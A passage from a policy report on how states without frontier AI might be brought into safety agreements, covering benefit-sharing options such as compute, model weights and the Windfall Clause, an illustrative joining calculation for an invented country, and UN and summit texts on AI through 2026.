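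Some of these countries could host the computers on which companies train advanced models, in national facilities or commercial data centres. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of which ranked among the world's 500 fastest. Developers in these countries can also modify open-weight models, perhaps removing safeguards or adding abilities. Companies hired workers there to rate models' answers, which was then a central part of training. Developing countries have also often changed the course of treaty negotiations, and Abungu and colleagues give climate and patents as examples. Governments that saw emission cuts as a threat to growth slowed the climate talks, while those that put public health above patents won easier access to medicines. If developing countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they might resist limits on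 it as some resisted emission cuts.

Events since 2023 have strengthened the point about data centres. Malaysia matters to the contest between Washington and Beijing because of the data centres it hosts, and its government said in November 2026 that it was considering a law to oversee them and the use of advanced chips. The point about workers has weakened, since companies now train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Hosting data centres also gives a country only limited leverage. Washington imposed its November rule on Malaysia and four other countries without needing their agreement, and Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia.

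They would have more influence over a treaty, because it would need their consent. One way to obtain that consent without creating havens would be to attach the heavy duties to the activity instead of the country. Every state would promise not to let anyone on its territory train a model above an agreed level of capability without outside tests. The promise would have no practical effect in Kenya until a company opened a large enough data centre there. Governments would not have to amend a list of countries or call themselves developed.

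Poorer countries would have good reason to distrust such an offer. Whoever could build frontier AI in 2026 would have trained their early models under almost no international rules, while later entrants would face tests that the leaders had largely designed. Many states without nuclear weapons already make a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

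## What could be shared with states that lack frontier AI, and at what risk?

Countries with frontier AI could make limits on it more acceptable to countries without it by offering benefits in return, such as money, chips, training or cheap use of their models. Policy researchers call this benefit-sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Its supporters' motives can conflict. A development agency may want to reduce poverty, the Kenyan government may want its own AI industry, and the US government may want allies and customers.

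### Six things a state could share

| What is shared | What the recipient gains | What it can lose later | Misuse or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Services without a data centre or AI researchers | All access, at once | Misuse that the provider fails to notice |
| Compute | Power to run models and train small ones | Rented time at once, owned chips as they age | Training of unsafe models, resale of chips |
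| Model weights | A copy it can run and change | Newer versions only | Removal of safeguards, unlimited copying |
| Training and evaluation skills | Its own engineers and testers | New methods, and people who emigrate | Help for new competitors, leaked tests |
| A share of profits | Money for any purpose | Future payments | Little, unless it buys chips |
| Early access to defensive tools | Time to repair weaknesses | The next tool | Attacks that use the same tool |

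Letting people use a model is the simplest form of sharing, since they need only a device and a connection. The provider can check requests and refuse dangerous ones. It can also exclude whole countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, according to Dennis and colleagues. Elsewhere the obstacle was price, because a $20 monthly subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in the poorest group of countries. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, so this barrier is shrinking for all but the newest models. The lack of a connection is harder to fix, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

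Companies also have little reason to build for customers who cannot pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would buy or develop models for people whom commercial developers neglect. It would work with local firms and governments to put the models to use.

A government can share compute by giving away chips or by paying for time on machines elsewhere. Rented time is easier to supervise, because the machines' owner can see roughly what kind of work they are doing and stop it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, proposes a shared facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory jointly funded by many governments. The AI version could be several linked centres in different countries. At about $30,000 a chip, a facility with 20,000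 advanced chips would cost $600 million before buildings and power, and would add about 0.1 per cent to the world's AI compute. That is far too little to compete with the leading companies but enough to run existing models for a great many people. It is also enough to train a fairly capable model, so the facility, unlike CERN, would need rules about training.

A country that holds a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the developer decides, and can adapt it to a local language without asking permission. But if researchers later find a dangerous flaw, the developer can correct its own version but not the copies it has shared.

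Skills are also hard to take back once shared, but the people who have them can emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. UNCTAD proposes an AI centre modelled on the Climate Technology Centre and Network. The climate centre's budget of roughly $10 million a year would buy only about 330 advanced chips, so an AI centre with the same budget could teach people to use compute but not supply much of it.

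Testing models is probably the most useful skill to share under a safety agreement, since a government that cannot test a model has to trust somebody else's results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pass to their counterparts abroad. The candidates include evaluation tools, test results and research plans. Sharing these would spare smaller institutes from repeating the work, but it carries some risk. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains clues about how to make one, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass.

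Defensive tools lose value quickly. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps a hospital most if it arrives before attackers have anything similar, so a month's head start may matter more than a lower price. But the model can also find weaknesses in other people's software, which is a reason to give it to a few trusted users first. Rivals sometimes share information for safety. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites because a collision would endanger every country's satellites.

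These benefits also depend on one another. A university can do little with free model weights if it has no chips to run them on, and a ministry that has chips still needs engineers to use them. A sharing programme that supplied only what its donors found convenient could therefore spend a lot of money with little effect.

### A share of the profits

Money avoids that problem because the recipient can buy whatever is missing. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. As with income tax, the rate rises with each slice of profit, but the slices are set as shares of world output. Companies owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. They owe 1 per cent on the slice between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on the slice between 1 and 10 per cent, and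 50 per cent on anything higher.

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

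That is more than three times the climate finance that developed countries reported for 2024. The clause would yield almost nothing at today's profits. The fuller report from the Future of Humanity Institute counts profits before income tax. On that basis, a company with $200 billion in profits, in a world economy of about $120 trillion, would owe 1 per cent of $80 billion, or $800 million.

American company directors must act in the company's interest, and giving away $488 billion seems to conflict with that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005, when Facebook was valued at only $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant was reasonable because nobody could count on that outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company with a 1 per cent chance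 of such a windfall would face an expected cost of about $650 million in 2019. (Ordinary discounting at their 10 per cent rate gives closer to $1.1 billion, but the argument still holds.) The argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so the companies with the best prospects have the most reason to refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that governments could tax the profits instead, but think the clause has two advantages. It needs only the firms' consent, and its money can be spent abroad, whereas legislatures mostly spend tax revenue at home. Aid figures support the second point. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

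It is less clear whether companies would keep such a promise. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to a mathematical model of firms competing to deploy AI before it is safe. Firms in the model gained from joining under a wide range of conditions, joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely had an incentive to leave once they learned how capable their rivals were.

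In the nearest real case, OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, after seeking a form that investors would find more attractive, and the non-profit took a stake of about 26 per cent instead. This does not refute the model, because OpenAI was bound alone and the clause is meant to bind several competitors. But it does show that a company may abandon a promise about distant profits when it needs money soon. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies and paid the dividends abroad, another option that Dennis and colleagues discuss, would cost its founders money immediately but would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

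### Tying benefits to safety rules

None of these transfers requires the recipient to do anything about safety. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposes an agreement that would. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to spread civilian nuclear technology while controlling its dangers. Members would hold frontier AI on their territory to common safety standards, and those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also keep chips, cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models from states outside the agreement.

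Each part supports the others. The benefits compensate states for the burden of the rules, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with looser rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and models. O'Keefe thinks this would work because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He wants recipients to help write the benefit-sharing terms from the start and to choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

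The World Internet Conference argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. China's dependence on foreign memory chips suggests that the controls have had more effect than the Conference claims. But O'Keefe accepts that the plan would be less effective if China built an independent chip industry, and that Chinese aid with fewer conditions could already compete with it.

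Certification relies more on access to markets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares this with civil aviation, where a country can keep out airlines from states with poor safety oversight. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a state would have to enforce the trade restrictions to be certified, so each new member would make staying out more costly.

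An airline's nationality is much easier to establish than the origin of AI in a supply chain. If an engineer in a certified country used an uncertified model to design one part of a washing machine, a customs officer could not tell. The ban might work for AI services and for products sold with a model inside them, but probably not for products that AI only helped to make.

### When is it worth joining?

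Joining an agreement is worthwhile for a state if the benefits minus the costs are at least as great as what it would gain by staying out. Suppose Aldora, the invented country that industrialised early and then declined, has no frontier AI but could host large data centres. An agreement offers it model access and compute that it values at $500 million a year. In return, it must license data centres, admit inspectors and turn away companies that refuse tests, which would cost it $200 million a year. If it stayed out, it would gain $250 million a year from commercial AI services, after paying for them. Membership would bring it $300 million a year after costs, so it joins.

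Suppose Aldora sees only an 80 per cent chance that the promised benefits will arrive. Joining means giving up its commercial contracts, so if the provider defaults, Aldora gets nothing and still bears the cost of the rules. The expected value of membership is therefore $200 million (80 per cent of $500 million, less the $200 million cost of the rules), and Aldora stays out. It would need to be at least 90 per cent sure of delivery to join.

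If a free open-weight model raises what Aldora can get without joining to $400 million, even a perfectly reliable offer of $500 million is too small. Members can also fall back on the free model if a promise to them is broken, which reduces the damage, but in this example not by enough to make Aldora join. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Situation, $ million a year | Expected benefits | Cost | Net gain from joining | Gain outside | Decision |
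|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delivery | 500 | 200 | 300 | 250 | Joins |
| 80% chance of delivery | 400 | 200 | 200 | 250 | Stays out |
| Certain delivery, free model available | 500 | 200 | 300 | 400 | Stays out |
| 80% chance of delivery, free model as fallback | 480 | 200 | 280 | 400 | Stays out |
| Certain delivery, free model, trade limits on outsiders | 500 | 200 | 300 | 250 | Joins |

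In the last row, members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs Aldora $150 million if it stays out. It joins and ends up with $300 million, less than the $400 million it would have had if nobody had proposed an agreement. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that they gained from the agreement. Dennis and colleagues warn of a similar form of coercion, in which powerful states restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions.

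The calculation also shows why payment for restraint is a poor form of aid. Kenya gives up almost nothing by promising not to host unsafe frontier training, so a small benefit would be enough to persuade it to join. The Emirates or Malaysia could lose billions of dollars of investment and would need far more. If a fund paid states for what they gave up, most of its money would go to these richer hosts, but they would not join if it paid according to need. States would also have an incentive to exaggerate their AI plans before negotiating.

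### Open-weight models as a free alternative

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Open-weight models blur the distinction, since companies publish them for commercial reasons but poorer countries still receive them. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times. India's national AI programme encourages developers to build on them, and UNCTAD wants to connect the world's scattered collections of open models and data under common standards.

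Open release is the most dependable form of sharing for a country that worries about being cut off, because no later government or owner can withdraw a published model. It also does the least for a safety agreement, because countries can use the model whether or not they sign, so access to it cannot be a reward for signing. A coalition that hoped to attract members by offering access to models would have a reason to discourage open releases, and poorer countries would have a reason to resist.

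The supply of open-weight models could still shrink, because the best ones come from Chinese companies and Beijing is tightening its export rules. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Kenyan could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but the Chinese company might need permission to install a restricted model in a Kenyan data centre.

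The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. Countries can therefore keep the models they have, but officials could delay or refuse a licence for a future model. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If Beijing used these powers to hold back its best models, Aldora would get less by staying outside an agreement, so it would be easier to persuade to join.

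### Dependence and broken promises

A health ministry that builds its clinics' record-keeping and diagnosis around a foreign model can save money for years but become too dependent on the provider to refuse its demands. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country which planned around promised benefits and then lost them could end up more vulnerable than before. Conditions on access can also leave a country dependent, even if the provider keeps its word, for instance if the country must use only that company's cloud or may not develop competing models.

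Some advocates of sharing AI want recipient countries to depend on the supplier. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the American government to support useful AI applications abroad partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A country with good American applications would have less reason to build its own large data centres. That could limit the spread of dangerous capabilities and save poorer countries from wasting money, but it would also leave them with less bargaining power when the terms changed.

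The terms of access to AI can change quickly. The Biden administration's three-tier export rule, issued in January 2025, covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The rule was withdrawn in May, so a government that had signed contracts based on its tier would have had to reconsider them. Developing countries have also faced delays in climate agreements, where the finance promised for 2020 arrived two years late.

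Donors can make their promises more believable by paying in advance, putting the money in an independent fund, or delivering in instalments while the recipient complies. With quarterly instalments, neither side can lose much more than a quarter's worth before stopping. But this works only if both sides can stop on equal terms, and a country that turned away a data centre in the first year cannot get the investor back if the donor stops paying in the third.

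Recipients can protect themselves by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute. UNCTAD suggests that developing countries buy together, which would give them more weight in negotiations. These measures reduce the provider's power to cut off a country unfairly and, equally, its power to punish a country that breaks the safety rules.

### Diverted chips and faster races

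O'Keefe's main worry about his proposal is that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Providers could prevent this by keeping the hardware on their own territory and sharing it over the internet, but recipients would then depend on them more. Chips that run only in an approved setting might allow a compromise, though O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded attacker.

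Theft on a smaller scale would add little to existing smuggling. If smugglers took a tenth of the chips from a shared facility of 20,000, they would gain 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Commercial sales are a much larger source of leaks than any sharing programme proposed so far. That would change if donors gave away hundreds of thousands of chips to win members.

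Sharing could also bring a new competitor into the race to build frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues draw on a model of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe for this point, and add that developers with more rivals may cut safety testing to release products sooner. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state that is behind, and taking part costs 20. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, its expected winnings are only 10, so it stays out. If the leader shares its training methods and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the expected winnings are 30, and the state enters for a net gain of 10. The leader could prevent this by promising the state 15 from its profits, payable only if the state stays out.

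The danger therefore depends on who receives the help. Training methods could change what a state attempts if it already has tens of thousands of chips, but would make no difference to the race if it has only a few hundred. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow tools for health, farming and public services, which poorer countries need and which carry little risk of misuse. Such help can do little to secure restraint, however, because a donor cannot take back a fibre-optic cable if the recipient breaks its word, and a farming app is worth too little to persuade Malaysia to turn away a data centre.

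## What have governments asked for and agreed on AI so far?

So far, governments have adopted resolutions that make recommendations and declarations that state aims, and have set up a forum for discussion. None has accepted limits on frontier AI in return for money, chips or models. China's new AI organisation is based on a treaty, but no country ratified it until China did in November 2026.

| Text | Who backed it | Does it bind states? | Money attached |
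|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States and over 120 co-sponsors; no vote | No | None |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China and over 140 co-sponsors; no vote | No | None |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members; no vote | No | None, only a request for funding ideas |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and a dialogue, August 2025 | UN members, by consensus | No duties for states | None for national AI projects |
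| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 92 countries by March 2026 | No | None |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | None in the Chinese foreign ministry's account |
| Co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue, September 2026 | The two co-chairs | No | None |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed immediately. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no separate duties or fund for developing countries. Each party can choose how to apply it to private companies, a limited form of self-differentiation.

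### The UN texts of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024. In it, the Assembly asks governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). China followed in July with a resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The two countries supported each other's resolutions. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither covers military AI.

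Both resolutions call for help for developing countries, but neither specifies which states must provide it or how much. The climate convention lists its donor countries in Annex II, whereas the AI resolutions address all UN members and don't commit any particular government to help.

The Global Digital Compact, a statement of aims on digital technology that UN members adopted that September, is no more binding but has had more practical effect. In it, members agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They also asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for ideas on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. Because the request covered only voluntary finance, no state could later use the compact to argue that another owed it money, an issue climate negotiators have fought over since 1992.

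### A panel and a forum

The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They assess existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, but cannot set rules. According to South Centre, some commentators compare the panel to the UN's climate panel, whose findings have guided governments without binding them.

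The consensus behind the panel lasted less than six months. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, two abstained and some 70 did not vote. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The panel started work anyway, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It can use published research without the US government's help, but it has no right to see what American companies know about their unreleased models.

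The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes its mandate as discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, so nobody expected a decision. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, far more countries took part than belong to the G7 or the OECD, where rich countries had written most of the earlier principles on AI.

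The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They found "emerging convergence" on four points, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them needs sustained investment.
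- Governments must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs also stressed that countries need capacity, not only access. A clinic in Malawi has access if it can use a foreign chatbot, but Malawi has capacity only if its own people can build such a system, or at least test one and decide whether to allow it. Building capacity costs more than providing access alone, because the price of access falls every year but the cost of training engineers does not.

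The summary is the co-chairs' own account. Delegations did not negotiate it line by line, so a government that disagrees with a sentence does not need to contest it. The agreement it records is also uneven. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, writing for EJIL: Talk!, found that the statements by the G77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred in almost all the statements, and the three lawyers think it could produce commitments. They may be right, but the theme was also easy to support in Geneva because no delegation had to say who would pay.

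The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to look for common understandings on priority subjects. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept, a tension climate negotiators would recognise.

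### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Later summits in Seoul and Paris gave more attention to innovation and investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025.

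India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, in New Delhi in February 2026. South Centre praises it for putting developing countries' concerns first. The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, beginning with "democratising AI resources". It takes note of several voluntary schemes, including a charter on access to basic AI resources and a platform where countries can copy AI projects that have worked elsewhere. AI companies separately committed to publish more about how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages.

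The declaration had 92 signatories by March 2026, and this time the United States and China both signed. South Centre itself calls the language aspirational. The text required so little of its signatories that the American delegation could sign it even though its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

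China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no other country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai a year later.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that representatives of 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. In November the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). These 37 signatories plus China make 38 if the original 29 did not include China. Otherwise one more country must have signed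 with less publicity.

The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it is much less clear what this one requires of them. The foreign ministry describes an "independent intergovernmental" body that will promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither statement mentions testing models or limiting what companies may train. On that description, joining commits a developing country to little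 and may bring it training or equipment. The organisation could therefore grow quickly without doing anything about the risks of frontier AI.

### Does any of these texts use CBDR?

CBDR does not appear in the two UN resolutions of 2024, in the AI section of the Global Digital Compact, or in the resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue. UN members adopted the compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, which does include the principle in its passage on climate change.

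Other groupings use different language. The BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, said in July 2025 that global rules on AI should meet the needs of the Global South and respect sovereignty. China describes its new organisation with the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Civil society networks did ask the Geneva meeting to apply CBDR to AI, as CADE reports, but the co-chairs did not include the demand in their four points of convergence.

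One likely reason is that CBDR is most useful to a country facing a duty it wants to avoid or delay, and none of these texts imposes such a duty. China also has less reason to promote the principle here than in climate talks, because dividing duties by who makes frontier AI would put it in the group with more duties, alongside the United States, while "joint contribution" would not.

Developing countries may still raise the principle once someone proposes a binding rule. The G77 and China have so far treated the UN texts as foundations. In Geneva, the G77 called them part of an "emerging United Nations architecture" for governing AI.

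### What governments asked for in September 2026

AI dominated the UN's annual meeting of leaders in September 2026. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Researchers and company executives had argued in the weeks before the meeting over whether to slow the development of frontier models.

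Finland and Norway opened the week with a non-binding call to bring those models under control. They asked for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and wanted governments to consider a new international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Norway counted 22 leaders as supporters at the launch.

Developing countries responded in different ways. Pakistan came closest to the Nordic position. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A rule that lets existing companies keep their best models but stops newcomers from catching up would be gatekeeping in this sense. Dar had signed the Shanghai agreement for Pakistan two months earlier, so his government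 was pursuing access through China while it considered limits at the UN.

Nigeria objected to starting from AI's risks. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, who accepted that AI could be used in war but stressed what it could do for health, schools and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also opposed early regulation, but his concern was freedom for business rather than development. He offered AI companies limited liability and tax incentives, and argued that state control lets some people limit what everyone else can create. Both countries would be difficult to recruit for a strict treaty.

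Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said that a common legal framework was long overdue and called for a UN convention on AI. Türkiye is still in Annex I of the climate convention, so it is a developing country on AI mainly by its own account. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had a chance to shape, though she did not explicitly ask for a convention.

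India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. This resembles the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that India did not pair it with a promise of restraint. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, was less concerned with his country having its own models and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a UN fund for AI capacity and linked AI to the cobalt the country mines. South Africa likewise cited Africa's minerals in claiming a say in the rules.

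Suppose the Finnish and Norwegian proposals became a treaty under which no company could train a model above a certain level of capability without outside tests. Bangladesh would lose nothing, since nobody is about to train such a model there. Pakistan might accept if the rule applied equally to American and Chinese companies. India could object that foreign testers would decide which models Indian companies could train, and Nigeria might see the treaty as a distraction from work on electricity and skills. Türkiye and Barbados would probably care most about who wrote the rules.

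All of these governments except Argentina could still support a demand for money, training or a larger say, much as the demand for finance held the G77 together in climate talks.

The AI demands also differ from the climate ones in that most developing countries in 2026 asked to take part in an industry they barely have, whereas in 1995 developing countries asked for an exemption from limits on emissions from their existing power stations and factories. A temporary exemption from AI safety tests would do little for Bangladesh and would not address Pakistan's fear of being shut out.

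Guterres compared AI with climate change at the same meetings. According to Dunya News, he said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both and that states should act together. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (蔺, 2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The comparison is fair as a warning about delay, but an equal voice in the climate talks protected developing countries from unwanted duties without getting them the promised money on time.

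### Washington and Beijing

President Trump took the opposite view that week, dismissing concerns about the risks of AI as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". His government had already voted against the UN panel and has shown no interest in a UN treaty.

The United States and China agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Axios reported that Washington announced the dialogue in September, after another summit, together with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders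 had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

A deal between the United States and China could cover most of the danger, since their companies make nearly all frontier models. It would also be quicker to negotiate than a convention with more than 190 parties. But every other government would have to live with rules it had no part in writing, the complaint Barbados and South Africa made in New York. Even the climate wording the two countries agreed in 2014 entered the Paris Agreement only because other governments adopted it.

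Mottley followed up with a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November. Guterres used it to ask UN members to develop his framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Some small developing countries evidently want safety rules as much as Finland and Norway do. Like the islands in climate talks, they have few companies to protect and little means of defending themselves.

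### The sums asked for and the sums offered

In New Delhi, Guterres asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI. The fund would pay for skills, data, computing power and local institutions so that poorer countries are not "logged out of the AI age", in the words of Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. His 2025 report to the General Assembly set the aim of a minimum level of AI capacity in every country. Contributions would be voluntary. The fund was still a proposal when the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed it in September 2026.

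African governments had asked for far more at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, where they proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with money from public, private and charitable sources. The table compares both requests with some of the larger pledges made elsewhere by governments, foundations and companies.

| | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked for** | | |
| Africa AI Fund, 2025 | $60 billion | Governments, investors and charities |
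| UN Global Fund for AI, 2026 | $3 billion | Voluntary contributions |
| **Pledged** | | |
| AI for Development initiative for Africa, 2025 | $1 billion | United Arab Emirates |
| Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit, 2025 | $400 million | Governments, foundations and companies |
| Global AI Opportunity Fund, 2024 | $120 million | Google |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | Over $100 million | Eight American companies |
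| AI for Development programme, 2023 | About $100 million | Britain, Canada and partners |

These pledges total about $1.7 billion, a little over half of what Guterres wants and about 3 per cent of what the African governments proposed. Even these figures make the donors look more generous than they are. None of the pledges was to the UN fund, some overlap because they involve the same companies, and the Emirates planned to deliver their money partly through an office that finances Emirati exports. The poorest countries could receive very little of the money as grants.

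The $3 billion would buy only a modest amount of computing. South Centre cites industry estimates that a data centre in Asia costs at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt to build, and that one in Africa can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average. A megawatt supports roughly 700 advanced chips, which cost another $21 million at $30,000 each. If the fund spent everything on computing, it could build about 110 megawatts with some 80,000 chips, less than half a per cent of the world's AI compute. Each of the G77's 134 members would get about 600 chips if they were divided equally, enough for a good university laboratory.

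If the same chips were combined into five regional centres, each region would have about 16,000, enough to serve millions of users. Participants at Bridgetown similarly asked governments, companies and charities to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools. The summit called on all three to invest more, but this call did not commit them to do so.

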